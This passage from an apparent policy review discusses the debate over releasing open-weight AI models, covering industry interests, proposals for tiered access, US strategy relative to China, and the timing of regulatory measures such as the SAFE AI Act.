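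Many signatories have a commercial interest in this position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and hosting companies need models to host. OpenAI and Google can support open weights in general while keeping their own best models closed. Their arguments may still be right, and smaller actors do benefit from open weights.

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan and colleagues also value open models, but want developers to show that a release would be safe before going ahead. Under their proposal, more capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They doubt that licence terms can enforce such limits, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

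Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. This would give users an alternative to Chinese models without a ban, though people who want a model without safeguards could still choose a Chinese one.

The main disagreement is over who has to prove what, and when. If the government waits for an open model to cause harm, it can restrict the next release but can't withdraw the one that caused it. Closed models may give some warning, but open models are only three to seven months behind, so regulators would have little time to act. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would allow emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect.
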